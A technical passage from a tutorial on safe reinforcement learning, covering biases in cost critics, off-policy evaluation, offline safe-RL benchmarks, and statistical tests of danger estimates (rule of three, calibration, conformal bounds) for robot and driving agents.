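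Milder overestimates also rule out good policies. If the critic adds 0.005 to the delivery robot's costs for going fast and going slow, the robot can go fast on only 21% of deliveries under the limit of 0.01, instead of 47%, and its average reward falls from 8.85 to 8.37. If the critic adds 0.01 to both, even going slow appears to break the limit. A learned multiplier would then rise forever, although the true cost of going slow is a tenth of the limit.

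A conservative critic can also distort the slope that algorithms such as TD3 follow to improve the policy. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) mapped the predictions of several critics on CarGoal2, a driving task with 20 hazards. An ordinary critic underestimated the extent of the hazards, while a conservative one raised the predicted cost almost everywhere. The mean squared error in the slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one, though the conservative critic was better at separating hazardous areas from safe ones.

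### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which weakens the conservative correction where the critic has enough data. For each sample, it calculates how sensitive the prediction is to the critic's parameters and how much of that sensitivity the rest of the training batch shares. These give an uncertainty score, which in a table of values would be close to 1/n for an entry that appears n times in the batch. The weight on the conservative term is the logarithm of one plus this score, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

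According to the paper, the conservative term should raise the estimates for randomly chosen actions when they look safer than the recorded one, but the signs in the printed formula would have the opposite effect.

The algorithm also tries to reduce the uncertainty itself. It takes the most uncertain samples and trains the critic towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby samples. If those are the recorded costs of single steps, as the notation suggests, this would pull the critic's estimate of *total* future cost downwards. For the patrol robot, the average cost of one step is 0.001, while the correct total is 0.1. Bethell and colleagues limit how far each update can move the critic. In their tests, removing these updates raised the cost during training on all six tasks.

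The new critic reduced the slope error on CarGoal2 to 0.10, 83% below the ordinary critic's. The reported reduction in violations of about 40% was on CarButton1 and is relative to DDPG, an algorithm with no safety constraint (conference version, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026). On that task, the new critic's average cost during training was 6.0, compared with 9.5 for DDPG and 5.6 for the conservative critic.

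They then ran each trained policy ten times. For the three hardest driving tasks, all with a cost limit of 5, the table shows the average cost and the share of runs that completed the task.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
| CarButton1 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
| CarButton2 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

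The Uncertain Safety Critic was the only one of the three that always completed the task, so it did reduce excessive caution, but it was also well over the limit each time. The differences in cost are uncertain because there were only ten runs and the standard deviations were as large as the averages. The slope error also predicted reward poorly. On CarGoal2, the conservative critic's error was about 20 times as large, but its average reward during training was only slightly lower (8.65 against 8.84).

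### Which correction suits which symptom

The first step is to compare the critic's predictions with the costs that follow in fresh episodes, at several points in training and at more than one value of λ. The pattern of errors can help in choosing a correction.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates fall further below the true cost as λ rises | The policy seeks out low estimates | Several critics with a margin, as in CAL | Too large a margin rules out good policies |
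| Estimates are near zero early on and all the critics agree | Too few violations in the data | More unsafe samples, preferably simulated | A margin based on disagreement won't help |
| The agent keeps returning to known hazards | The critic underestimates or forgets them | A memory of unsafe states, as in MICE | No protection from new hazards |
| Estimates are low for actions that are rare in the buffer | The policy has moved away from its data | A conservative safety critic | Estimates for other actions can become too low |
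| The error changes sign during training | λ and the policy keep changing | An adaptive ensemble | Needs test episodes that contain some costs |
| The critic is accurate but the agent misses the limit | The algorithm averages over the wrong states | Estimates from the first state of each episode | Needs a separate store of first states |
| A learned model predicts safe plans that fail | Errors in the model | A penalty on the model's uncertainty, as in Ma and colleagues' method | May leave no acceptable policy |
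| Costs are rare but severe | Too few quantiles to represent them | More quantiles, before dropping any | Needs enough data on the worst outcomes |
| Estimates are high everywhere and the reward stops growing | Overcorrection | A smaller margin, or caution weighted by uncertainty | Violations may increase |

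## Estimating danger from a fixed set of records

Several of those corrections depend on running the current policy to measure its cost. A hospital can't try an untested dosing policy on patients to see how many injuries it causes, and a car company may have only the logs of its human drivers. The designer then has to judge a new policy from records that other policies produced, a task called off-policy evaluation.

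### What careful operators leave out

Suppose last year's operators sent the delivery robot out fast once in 1,000 deliveries. A log of 10,000 deliveries then contains about ten fast ones, and there is an 82% chance that none of them ended in a fall. If a new policy would go fast 90% of the time, its true danger is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0181. If the log contains no fast falls, the estimate from the log is about 0.0001.

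Careful operators also go fast only when conditions look safe. If the log omits the information they used to judge this, going fast will seem safer than it is, as with the hidden moisture sensor earlier. On longer tasks, the log may contain every action but still lack the combinations of states and actions that the new policy would reach.

The rest of the example returns to last year's log, which has more fast deliveries. Of its 10,000 deliveries under the old policy, 1,000 (10%) were fast, with 20 falls, and 9,000 were slow, with 9 falls. The overall rate of falls, 0.0029, is far too low an estimate for a faster policy.

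### Importance-weighted returns

One way to correct the rate is to weight each record by how much more often the new policy would have produced it:

1. For each decision, divide the probability that the new policy gives the recorded action by the probability that the old policy gave it.
2. Multiply these ratios over the whole trajectory.
3. Multiply the trajectory's total cost by the result, and average over the log.

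A fast delivery gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a slow one gets 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The estimate is (20 × 9 + 9 × 0.11)/10,000 = 0.0181, which is correct. But each fall on a fast delivery counts nine times, so the estimate is noisier. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 49,000 logged deliveries, compared with about 5,400 deliveries made by the new policy.

The old policy's probabilities have to be right too, and human operators don't write them down. If an engineer believes the operators went fast 20% of the time, the weight for fast drops to 4.5 and the estimate drops to 0.0091, so the new policy wrongly appears to meet the limit of 0.01.

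Longer trajectories make the noise far worse. Suppose a route has several stretches, and the robot chooses fast or slow on each and can get up and carry on after a fall. The average squared weight is roughly the number of logged routes needed to give as much information as one route from the new policy.

| Stretches | Weight of an all-fast route | Share of logged routes that are all fast | Average squared weight |
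|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 in 10 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 81 | 1 in 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 1 in 100,000 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1.2 billion |

When routes have ten stretches, the new policy goes fast on at least seven of them 99% of the time. A log of 10,000 routes has only a 9% chance of containing at least one such route. In logs without one, the estimated cost averages 0.0016, while the true cost is 0.181. A single log therefore almost always gives an estimate that is far too low. The estimator is still unbiased, because very occasionally a log contains such a route with a fall on it, and the estimate is then far too high.

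A common refinement weights each cost only by the choices made up to that point. This helps with falls early in a route but not with those on the last stretch.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed an estimator that avoids these products. Fitted Q evaluation turns the temporal-difference update into a series of ordinary regressions. Applied to cost, it works as follows:

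1. Start with any function Q₀, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every record (s, a, c, s′), compute the target c + γQ₀(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the new policy would take in s′. If that policy randomises, average over its actions.
3. Fit a new function Q₁ to all the targets at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the latest function, for K rounds in total.
5. Average Q_K over the starting states, using the new policy's first actions.

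For a single delivery, this method estimates the danger of each action separately and averages the results with weights of 90% and 10%. Its typical error on the log of 10,000 is 22%, the same as with importance weights. On the ten-stretch route, however, its typical error is only 7%. The log has about 1,000 fast attempts at every stretch, and the method can add up the dangers of the separate stretches even if the log contains no route that was fast throughout.

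As with other bootstrapped estimates, that advantage depends on the Markov property. Whole-trajectory weights can in principle do without it, given enough data.

The estimate also depends on the number of rounds. If it starts from zero, then after K rounds it includes only the first K steps of cost. For the patrol robot, whose true discounted cost is 0.1, the estimate is 0.063 after 100 rounds and takes 459 rounds to come within 1% of the true value.

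Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error:

|estimate − truth| ≤ √γ/(1 − γ)^1.5 × [√β × (2b + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × c_max/√(1 − γ)]

Here b measures how poorly the chosen class of functions represents an update, ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows, and c_max is the largest cost of one step. β measures how much more often a state and action could occur under some policy than in the log. If a policy could reach a state and action that the log lacks, β is infinite and the bound is useless. Even with good coverage, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, β = 10 and ε = 0.001, it allows an error of about 3, which is thirty times the patrol robot's true cost.

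In practice the method did much better than that. Le and colleagues compared it with per-decision importance weights and with two "doubly robust" methods, which combine weights with a learned value. On FrozenLake, the small grid world, the method was about as accurate as the doubly robust methods. On a car-racing game with images as states and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, it was clearly more accurate than all three.

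In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) adapted Le and colleagues' full algorithm, which also learns the policy from the log, to three simulated walking robots, but it diverged on all three. They attribute the divergence to large errors in the estimated values of actions outside the data, and add that real logs rarely contain as much exploration as the theory assumes.

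Evaluating a fixed policy doesn't require taking a minimum over actions, so the minimisation bias described in the previous section doesn't arise in the targets. It returns if the designer chose the policy because it looked safe in the same log used to evaluate it.

### A benchmark for learning from logs

Much recent work aims only to produce a policy that turns out to be safe, without estimating how dangerous it is. The usual benchmark is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has 38 tasks from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Methods learn from the logged data alone, and the simulator then runs the finished policy. A normalised cost of 1 means that the policy's cost equals its limit.

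These logs differ a lot from a careful operator's. Liu and colleagues trained agents under many different cost limits, pooled more than 75,000 trajectories and thinned out the overrepresented types. The data therefore contain many unsafe trajectories, and their share doesn't show how often any one policy behaves unsafely. But the benchmark includes a filter that deletes trajectories within chosen ranges of cost and reward, to imitate data from over-cautious or reckless operators.

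The methods differ mainly in how they treat the unsafe trajectories. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) ran several of them on all 38 tasks, with three cost limits each. The table gives average normalised reward, with normalised cost in brackets.

| Treatment of unsafe trajectories | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
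|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate them along with the rest (BC-All) | 0.46 (3.03) | 0.64 (3.36) | 0.42 (2.06) |
| Drop them and imitate the rest (BC-Safe) | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.18 (0.58) |
| Keep them as negative examples (TraC) | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| Penalise unsafe and unfamiliar actions (CPQ) | 0.27 (2.79) | 0.33 (1.12) | −0.06 (0.06) |

### Dropping unsafe trajectories

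Dropping the unsafe trajectories works surprisingly well here, given how badly selection by outcome distorts a cost critic. An imitator has no cost critic and copies the remaining trajectories, so the filter has to remove dangerous behaviour. Whether it does depends on how closely a trajectory's outcome reflects the behaviour in it.

Removing all 29 falls from the delivery robot's log hardly changes what the imitator learns. The log still has 980 fast deliveries out of 9,971, so the imitator goes fast 9.8% of the time instead of 10%. Nearly all the risky deliveries ended without a fall and therefore stayed in the log. In DSRL, cost builds up over hundreds of steps, so the total is a much better indicator of how the agent behaved.

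*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compared this approach with more elaborate methods on 15 DSRL tasks. Imitating only the safe trajectories kept the average cost within budget on 12 tasks. CPQ did so on four, even though it uses a cost for every step. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that picks actions to match a requested reward and cost, did so on five.

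They also tried giving more weight to individual steps with a good safety value when training the imitator. This failed even with exact costs. On two walking tasks with a budget of 20, the resulting policies reached costs of 235 and 169. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a whole sequence of actions, and weighting the steps one by one breaks up the sequence. These weights were meant to change the policy by favouring safe steps, so their failure isn't evidence against weights that restore the right frequencies for a cost critic.

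Labelling every trajectory may be impossible, so Haroon and Fleming's own method ranks trajectories with a model trained on comparisons of short clips. It then checks the ranking against 200 trajectories labelled as over or under budget. This check has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. The method also stayed within budget on 12 tasks, but it could certify a selection on only four.

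The certificate applies to the data and does not guarantee that the policy is safe. Imitators trained only on safe trajectories still exceeded the budget on three tasks, and on the worst of them the average cost was 44 against a limit of 25. Small copying errors can lead an imitator into states that the safe trajectories never visited, where it has no examples to copy.

Xu and colleagues raise a different objection, that unsafe runs often contain the steps with the highest rewards. For example, a robot that moved quickly through three rooms and fell in the fourth may have acted well in the first three.

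### Keeping them as negative examples

Of the robot's 29 falls, 20 followed a fast delivery, compared with about 10% of the deliveries that ended well. Dropping the falls removes this contrast, which is the log's best evidence about what causes them.

TraC, the method Gong and colleagues propose, is meant to use it. It puts safe, high-reward trajectories in one set, and all unsafe trajectories and some safe, low-reward ones in another. The policy then learns to make the first set more likely and the second less likely, relative to a reference policy that imitates the whole log. In the table above, TraC achieved higher reward than BC-Safe in all three simulators and stayed within the limit on average.

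The unsafe examples are little use on their own. In tests on three tasks, policies trained only on undesirable trajectories usually earned very low rewards, and on one task their cost was also very high. These policies had learned what to avoid without learning what to do instead. Training only on the desirable set gave high reward at fairly low cost, and using both sets did best. TraC also gives every unsafe trajectory the same weight, so a run just over the limit counts as much as one far over it.

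Some logs record no costs and contain only a few demonstrations that someone has marked as unsafe, alongside a large mixed set of trajectories. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost for each step by requiring that the marked trajectories have a higher total cost than those from the mixed set. A cost critic learns from these inferred costs, and the policy imitates the mixed set while keeping the predicted cost under a limit. The same group's earlier paper, *SafeMIL* (2025), also infers which steps were risky from labels on whole trajectories.

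Comparisons of this kind can rank behaviour, but they don't fix a scale. Adding the same cost to every step of two equally long trajectories doesn't change how they compare, so a limit on the inferred cost has no clear meaning in falls per delivery. A hazard that no demonstration contains may also get no cost.

*DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten safe trajectories, ten high-performing ones and the unlabelled log, and needs neither costs nor unsafe demonstrations. It met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 tasks.

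### Penalising danger and ignorance alike

Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps the unsafe records and trains a cost critic on them. It has three steps:

1. The cost critic learns by temporal differences, with an extra term that raises its estimates for unfamiliar actions to about 1.5 times the cost limit. A generative model trained on the log decides which actions are unfamiliar.
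2. The reward critic counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise it counts zero.
3. The policy maximises the reward value, again counting zero for any action over the limit.

Counting zero is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which the paper assumes.

The aim is sensible, since a robot shouldn't rely on a guess to stay safe, but CPQ's method makes the danger estimates ambiguous. With a limit of 0.01, CPQ pushes the estimate for every unfamiliar action to about 0.015. An estimate of 0.015 could then mean that the robot falls on 1.5% of attempts, or that nobody has ever tried the action. A gentle detour with a true danger of 0.0005 gets the same estimate as a jump down the stairs. If the designer relaxes the limit to 0.02, both estimates rise to 0.03, although neither action has become more dangerous.

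An action known to be dangerous should stay forbidden, but an unfamiliar one may be worth testing in a simulator. A designer can distinguish the two by storing an estimate of danger and a separate measure of how much data supports it. The policy can still avoid any action with a high danger estimate or too little supporting data.

Bootstrapping also passes the inflated figures back to familiar actions that lead towards unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues call their critic "distorted" and report that it worked badly with an ordinary multiplier, so they use it only as a yes-or-no test. They also found that the generative model sometimes flagged familiar actions by mistake. Their proof that unfamiliar actions end up above the limit assumes the log contains those actions at least occasionally, so it doesn't cover actions that are missing altogether.

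On the three walking robots, with half the data from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one, CPQ earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and stayed within the cost limit. It did worse on the DSRL benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured costs of 9.7 and 12.5 times the limit on two car-navigation tasks, where the critic evidently failed to flag dangerous actions. In MetaDrive, both cost and reward were almost zero because the car hardly drove. They conclude that estimating cost accurately is the key challenge for methods of this type. When they relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's performance on Safety-Gymnasium tasks collapsed.

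### Upper bounds and feasibility critics

A milder form of caution is to raise the estimate in proportion to the critic's uncertainty. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ensemble upper bound as CAL. A diffusion model, a type of generative model, learns how the operators in the log behaved, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to that behaviour. If the upper bound is well under the limit, the policy update optimises only reward. If it is well over, the update reduces only cost. In between, the update combines the two directions after removing the parts that conflict.

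On four DSRL walking tasks with speed limits, this was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit every time, with costs between 0 and 0.89 times the limit. CPQ's cost reached 14.7 times the limit on one task. Guo and colleagues don't report whether the upper bound exceeded the true cost.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one only weakly limits its extra cost. The paper bounds this extra cost by a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a divergence of 0.01 between the policies gives a bound of more than 1,400, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

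*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sequence model, but adds a penalty based on learned reward and cost critics. It reports better results than strong earlier methods across the 38 tasks.

The most detailed recent comparison is in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight methods on 26 DSRL tasks under strict limits. Only the paper's own method, FOCAL, and the earlier FISOR stayed within the limit on every task. CPQ repeated its earlier pattern, with an average cost of 11.5 times the limit in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.24 times the limit in MetaDrive, where its reward was again slightly negative.

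FISOR and FOCAL both learn the worst future constraint value instead of the total cost. Their critics select the safest next action only from those in the log, so they never have to estimate the danger of unfamiliar actions. FOCAL's critic trains on all unsafe records, but its policy update skips any record in which an apparently dangerous action follows an apparently safe state.

Their estimates still can't be read as probabilities of harm. A safe step scores −1 and a violation scores 25, and a state or action counts as safe if its estimate is at most zero. For the delivery robot, an exact critic of this kind would score going fast at about −0.49, because a 2% chance of 25 doesn't outweigh a 98% chance of −1. It would classify any single action with a risk below about 3.9% as safe, whatever limit the designer intended.

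## Testing a danger estimate before relying on it

A critic can look plausible throughout training and still be wrong about danger, and the log it learned from is often misleading in the same way. The most reliable check is to run the policy and count the failures. On a dangerous task, the engineer should do this in a simulator, because stepping in to prevent falls during a real trial would leave them out of the count.

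### Comparing predictions with fresh episodes

The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Run new episodes from the starting conditions that the robot will face in use.
3. Pick one state at random from each episode, and compare the critic's prediction there with the discounted cost that followed.
4. Average the differences over all episodes, then separately for each region, such as a part of the building, a type of action or a range of predicted danger.

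Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, also take one state per run. Neighbouring states in a run mostly share an outcome, so counting them all would make the test look larger than it is. To check an action that the policy rarely picks, the engineer can force that action once and then let the policy continue, as in the definition of Q_c.

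The split by region matters because errors can cancel. Suppose the delivery robot spends a tenth of its time near a staircase:

| Region | Share of visits | Predicted danger | True danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 90% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Near the stairs | 10% | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The average error is zero, but the critic underestimates the danger near the stairs by almost half. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* argues that underestimates do the most harm in such high-cost regions because they encourage the agent to enter, whereas overestimates keep it away. The engineer has to define the regions without looking at the outcomes, because even a perfect critic appears to have predicted too little danger for deliveries that ended in a fall.

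Test episodes also have to be long enough to include later costs. If the patrol robot's test runs stop after 50 steps, the discounted cost averages 0.04, and a correct prediction of 0.1 looks too high. Tabbara and colleagues account for the missing costs by adding the critic's own estimate at the point where a run stops. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 200 steps, that estimate would have a weight of 0.13, so the test would partly compare the critic with itself. After 459 steps, the weight is below 0.01.

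### How many episodes are enough

If the true fall rate is p, the chance of seeing no falls in n episodes is (1 − p)^n, which gives the earlier figure of 13% for a rate of 0.02 and 100 episodes. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report no complications, for any n above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that an exact formula also allows other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

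The bound rises if the robot does fall during the test. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the true rate.

| Falls seen | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 3,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.0047 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.102 | 0.0105 | 0.0035 |

With a limit of 0.01, 100 episodes without a fall are too few to confirm that a policy is safe enough. That takes 299 episodes without a fall, and ruling out a rate above 0.001 takes about 3,000. A policy also needs a true rate well below the limit to pass reliably. To pass a 1,000-episode test for the 0.01 limit, it must fall no more than four times, and a policy with a true rate of 0.005 has only a 44% chance of doing so.

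To measure critic bias, as described earlier, Wu and colleagues used 100 episodes and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* used 1,000. If a critic predicts a fall rate of 0.01 and the true rate is 0.02, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the error only 14% of the time with 100 episodes and about 85% of the time with 1,000. Estimates are easier to test on the papers' own tasks because costs occur often. If an episode's cost averages 25 with a standard deviation of 25, 100 episodes give the average to within about 10%.

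Testing each region separately takes many more episodes. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups in drug trials. Likewise, if only 60 of 3,000 clean episodes went near the stairs, the bound there is 3/60, or 0.05. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in 20 regional bounds at once should replace the 3 with 6. Rare-event sampling in a simulator can reduce the number of episodes needed if the engineer knows how often the rare conditions really occur.

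The rule bounds the probability of any violation, which may say little about total cost. If a patrol could make up to 1,000 contacts, then 3,000 clean patrols only show that the average is below about one contact per patrol, since one patrol in a thousand might go completely wrong. A more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, covers any cost between 0 and B:

true average ≤ observed average + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

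Here δ is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 deliveries without a fall, the bound is 0.039 at 95% confidence, 13 times the rule-of-three bound. The multiplier k in CAL's ensemble bound doesn't correspond to any known confidence level.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The engineer groups the test cases by predicted danger, then plots the average prediction in each group against the share that ended in a violation. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. Fitting a line to the log odds summarises the curve:

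ln(observed odds) = intercept + slope × ln(predicted odds)

Ideally, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means the critic overestimates danger throughout, and a slope below 1 means its predictions are too extreme.

This test detects a fault that ranking tests miss. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using three methods to balance the training data between patients with and without the outcome. Their measure of ranking, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Balancing lowered the ROC-AUC by no more than 0.01 but raised the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. *The harm of class imbalance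 corrections for risk prediction models* reports the same pattern with logistic regression, with greater damage when the outcome was rarer. For the delivery log that multiplied all the odds by 344, the curve would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −5.84.

Subtracting 5.84 from the log odds, the correction given earlier, may not be enough for a neural network, because its odds may not all shift by the same factor. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration didn't fully correct the overestimates, so the corrected critic also needs testing.

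Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, had more success with recalibration. They trained networks on balanced data to predict from camera images whether a simulated racing car would still be on the track some steps later. They then used separate data to adjust the predictions to match observed frequencies. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between prediction and frequency across groups of predictions. For one network predicting 60 steps ahead, recalibration reduced this error from 0.072 to 0.008.

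Single scores like these are less informative when violations are rare. With a fall rate of 0.02, a critic that always predicts zero has a calibration error of only 0.02. Its Brier score is 0.0200, compared with 0.0196 for a critic that always predicts the correct average. The dangerous end of the curve needs its own groups, because ten groups of equal size would mix the most dangerous 1% of cases with much safer ones.

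Calibration curves also require a critic that predicts probabilities. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that reachability values and barrier scores, which measure distance from failure in other ways, don't inherently correspond to the probability of staying safe. An engineer can still group states by score and record how often the states in each group lead to a violation.

### Missed dangers at the threshold in use

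A safety filter turns the estimate into a decision, so it needs a test at the threshold it will actually use. The false-negative rate is the share of violations that the critic failed to flag. (Mao and colleagues call these cases false *positives*, because their model predicts safety.) Suppose 10,000 test deliveries, which all continue whatever the critic predicts, include 200 falls:

| Critic | Falls flagged | Safe deliveries flagged | Accuracy | False-negative rate |
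|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Warns sometimes | 180 of 200 | 500 of 9,800 | 94.8% | 10% |

The useless critic is more accurate because almost every delivery is safe.

A high false-negative rate doesn't always mean that the estimates are wrong. If every fast delivery looks alike and has a danger of 0.02, a perfectly calibrated critic flags all of them at a threshold of 0.01 and none at 0.03. Raising the threshold therefore takes the false-negative rate among fast deliveries from 0% to 100% without any change to the critic.

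The precision of this rate depends on the number of violations in the test. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses fewer than 5% of falls, the test needs at least 59 falls, and the threshold must flag all of them. At a fall rate of 0.02 per episode, collecting 59 falls takes about 3,000 episodes. *SEVI* (2026), which trains robot arms on tasks such as inserting a USB plug, sets its thresholds with 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Even if a threshold caught all 50 failures, the true miss rate could be nearly 6%, with the same confidence. The even split also doesn't show how often failures happen.

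### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction sets thresholds and error margins from a limited number of test cases, without assuming a particular distribution of errors. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to systems that warn of danger. With 30 recorded dangerous situations and a target miss rate of 5%, the rule is to warn unless a new situation scores as safer than all 30. The guarantee assumes that the dangerous situations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new dangerous situation then has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring safest, so the miss rate is 3.2%. With N examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) also states.

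Luo and colleagues calculate that verifying a fixed threshold takes a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the target miss rate, while their conformal rule needs only about 1/ε. This comparison overstates the advantage, because a threshold that misses none of the test examples can be verified with about 3/ε of them. The conformal rule also needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. Its 3.2% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 30 examples an engineer might have collected. For any one set, there is a 21% chance (0.95^30) that the true miss rate is above 5%.

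Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, which would produce constant false alarms. With ten unsafe examples and a 5% target, any rule that uses just the order of the scores must flag at least 45% of safe situations. On real driving data, with about 50 unsafe examples in most experiments, false alarms were below 1% in many settings.

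Tabbara and colleagues apply a margin to the critic's value itself. They measure how far the critic overestimated safety in each of 10,000 test states, then subtract a high quantile of those errors from later predictions. For a cost critic, the engineer would add the margin instead. The method suits their task, where the same start and policy always lead to the same outcome, but it can fail completely when falls are random. If 2% of deliveries end in a fall, a critic that always predicts zero is exactly right on the other 98%, so the 95% quantile of its errors is zero and the margin adds nothing. The guarantee still holds because it covers single outcomes, not the probability of a fall.

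Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error in each group's average prediction. Their margins averaged 0.09 for the racing car and 0.04 for a pole-balancing task, which would be far too wide for a limit of 0.01.

### When the policy or environment changes

Using a bound can invalidate it by changing which states the system visits. Tabbara and colleagues' margin, for example, determines when a car hands control to a backup policy. They tested five critics in a simulated overtaking task, all with a nominal error level of 6% for the value estimates, not for collisions. With each critic tested in 50 trials, the car broke a safety rule in 2% to 22% of runs, compared with 46% without any filter. The critic with the widest margin performed worst. They suggest that the car switched to the backup policy too early, in states where that policy had little training.

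They therefore recommend testing the final system again on new episodes. After k violations in N episodes, they describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Its 5% point is the standard exact lower confidence bound on that probability, and with k = 0 it gives the rule of three. By this bound, the best critic's single violation in 50 trials is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 9%.

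Every policy update raises the same problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the test data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the old safety distance q before each update:

new distance = q + β × (largest change in the policy)

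If q is 0.30 metres, β is 2 and the policy changes by at most 0.05, the new distance is 0.40 metres. The guarantee depends on β, which limits how much a policy change can affect the prediction error. *SEVI* keeps its thresholds fixed while the policy continues to learn. Moving the thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9%, but that doesn't show whether the miss rate stayed the same.

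Choosing between policies after testing them brings back the minimisation bias. If ten policies all have a fall rate of 0.01 and each gets 300 test episodes, there is a 40% chance that at least one has no falls. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this problem when an engineer wants the boldest policy that still looks safe. Their method starts with data from a known safe policy and reweights it to estimate the risk of bolder candidates. It moves away from the safe policy only while every candidate so far meets the limit, after an allowance for the worst possible next outcome. This keeps the expected risk within the limit, provided the environment stays the same.

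Even when expected risk is low, there can still be a substantial chance that the chosen policy exceeds the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how large the worst underestimate among all the candidate policies could be and adding that amount to every estimate. The method's guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold after only a few rounds. A simpler option is to pick one policy and test it again on new episodes.

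Even a frozen policy needs a new test if the environment changes. Mao and colleagues' image classifier misclassified 0.42% of unsafe racing-car images as safe under normal conditions. This rate rose to 52.78% on 500 forecasting-model images that looked very different from the training images. Adapting the classifier to each new image, without new labels, reduced the rate to 7.07%.

### Telling the faults apart

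Several faults can make the predictions too low or too high. This table lists their signs and a test for each.

| Fault | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded violations | Danger is too low, but the ranking may be right | Compare the violation count in the training data with the raw log; restore the missing records and retrain |
| Uncorrected balancing | Danger is too high, but the ranking is right | Change the batch ratio and see whether the predicted odds change with it |
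| Time limits treated as endings | Long-run cost is too low on tasks that continue | Run the frozen policy well past the training time limit; check how the log marks timeouts |
| Stale penalties | A single critic's values don't match returns at the current λ | Recompute every stored reward with the current λ and retrain |
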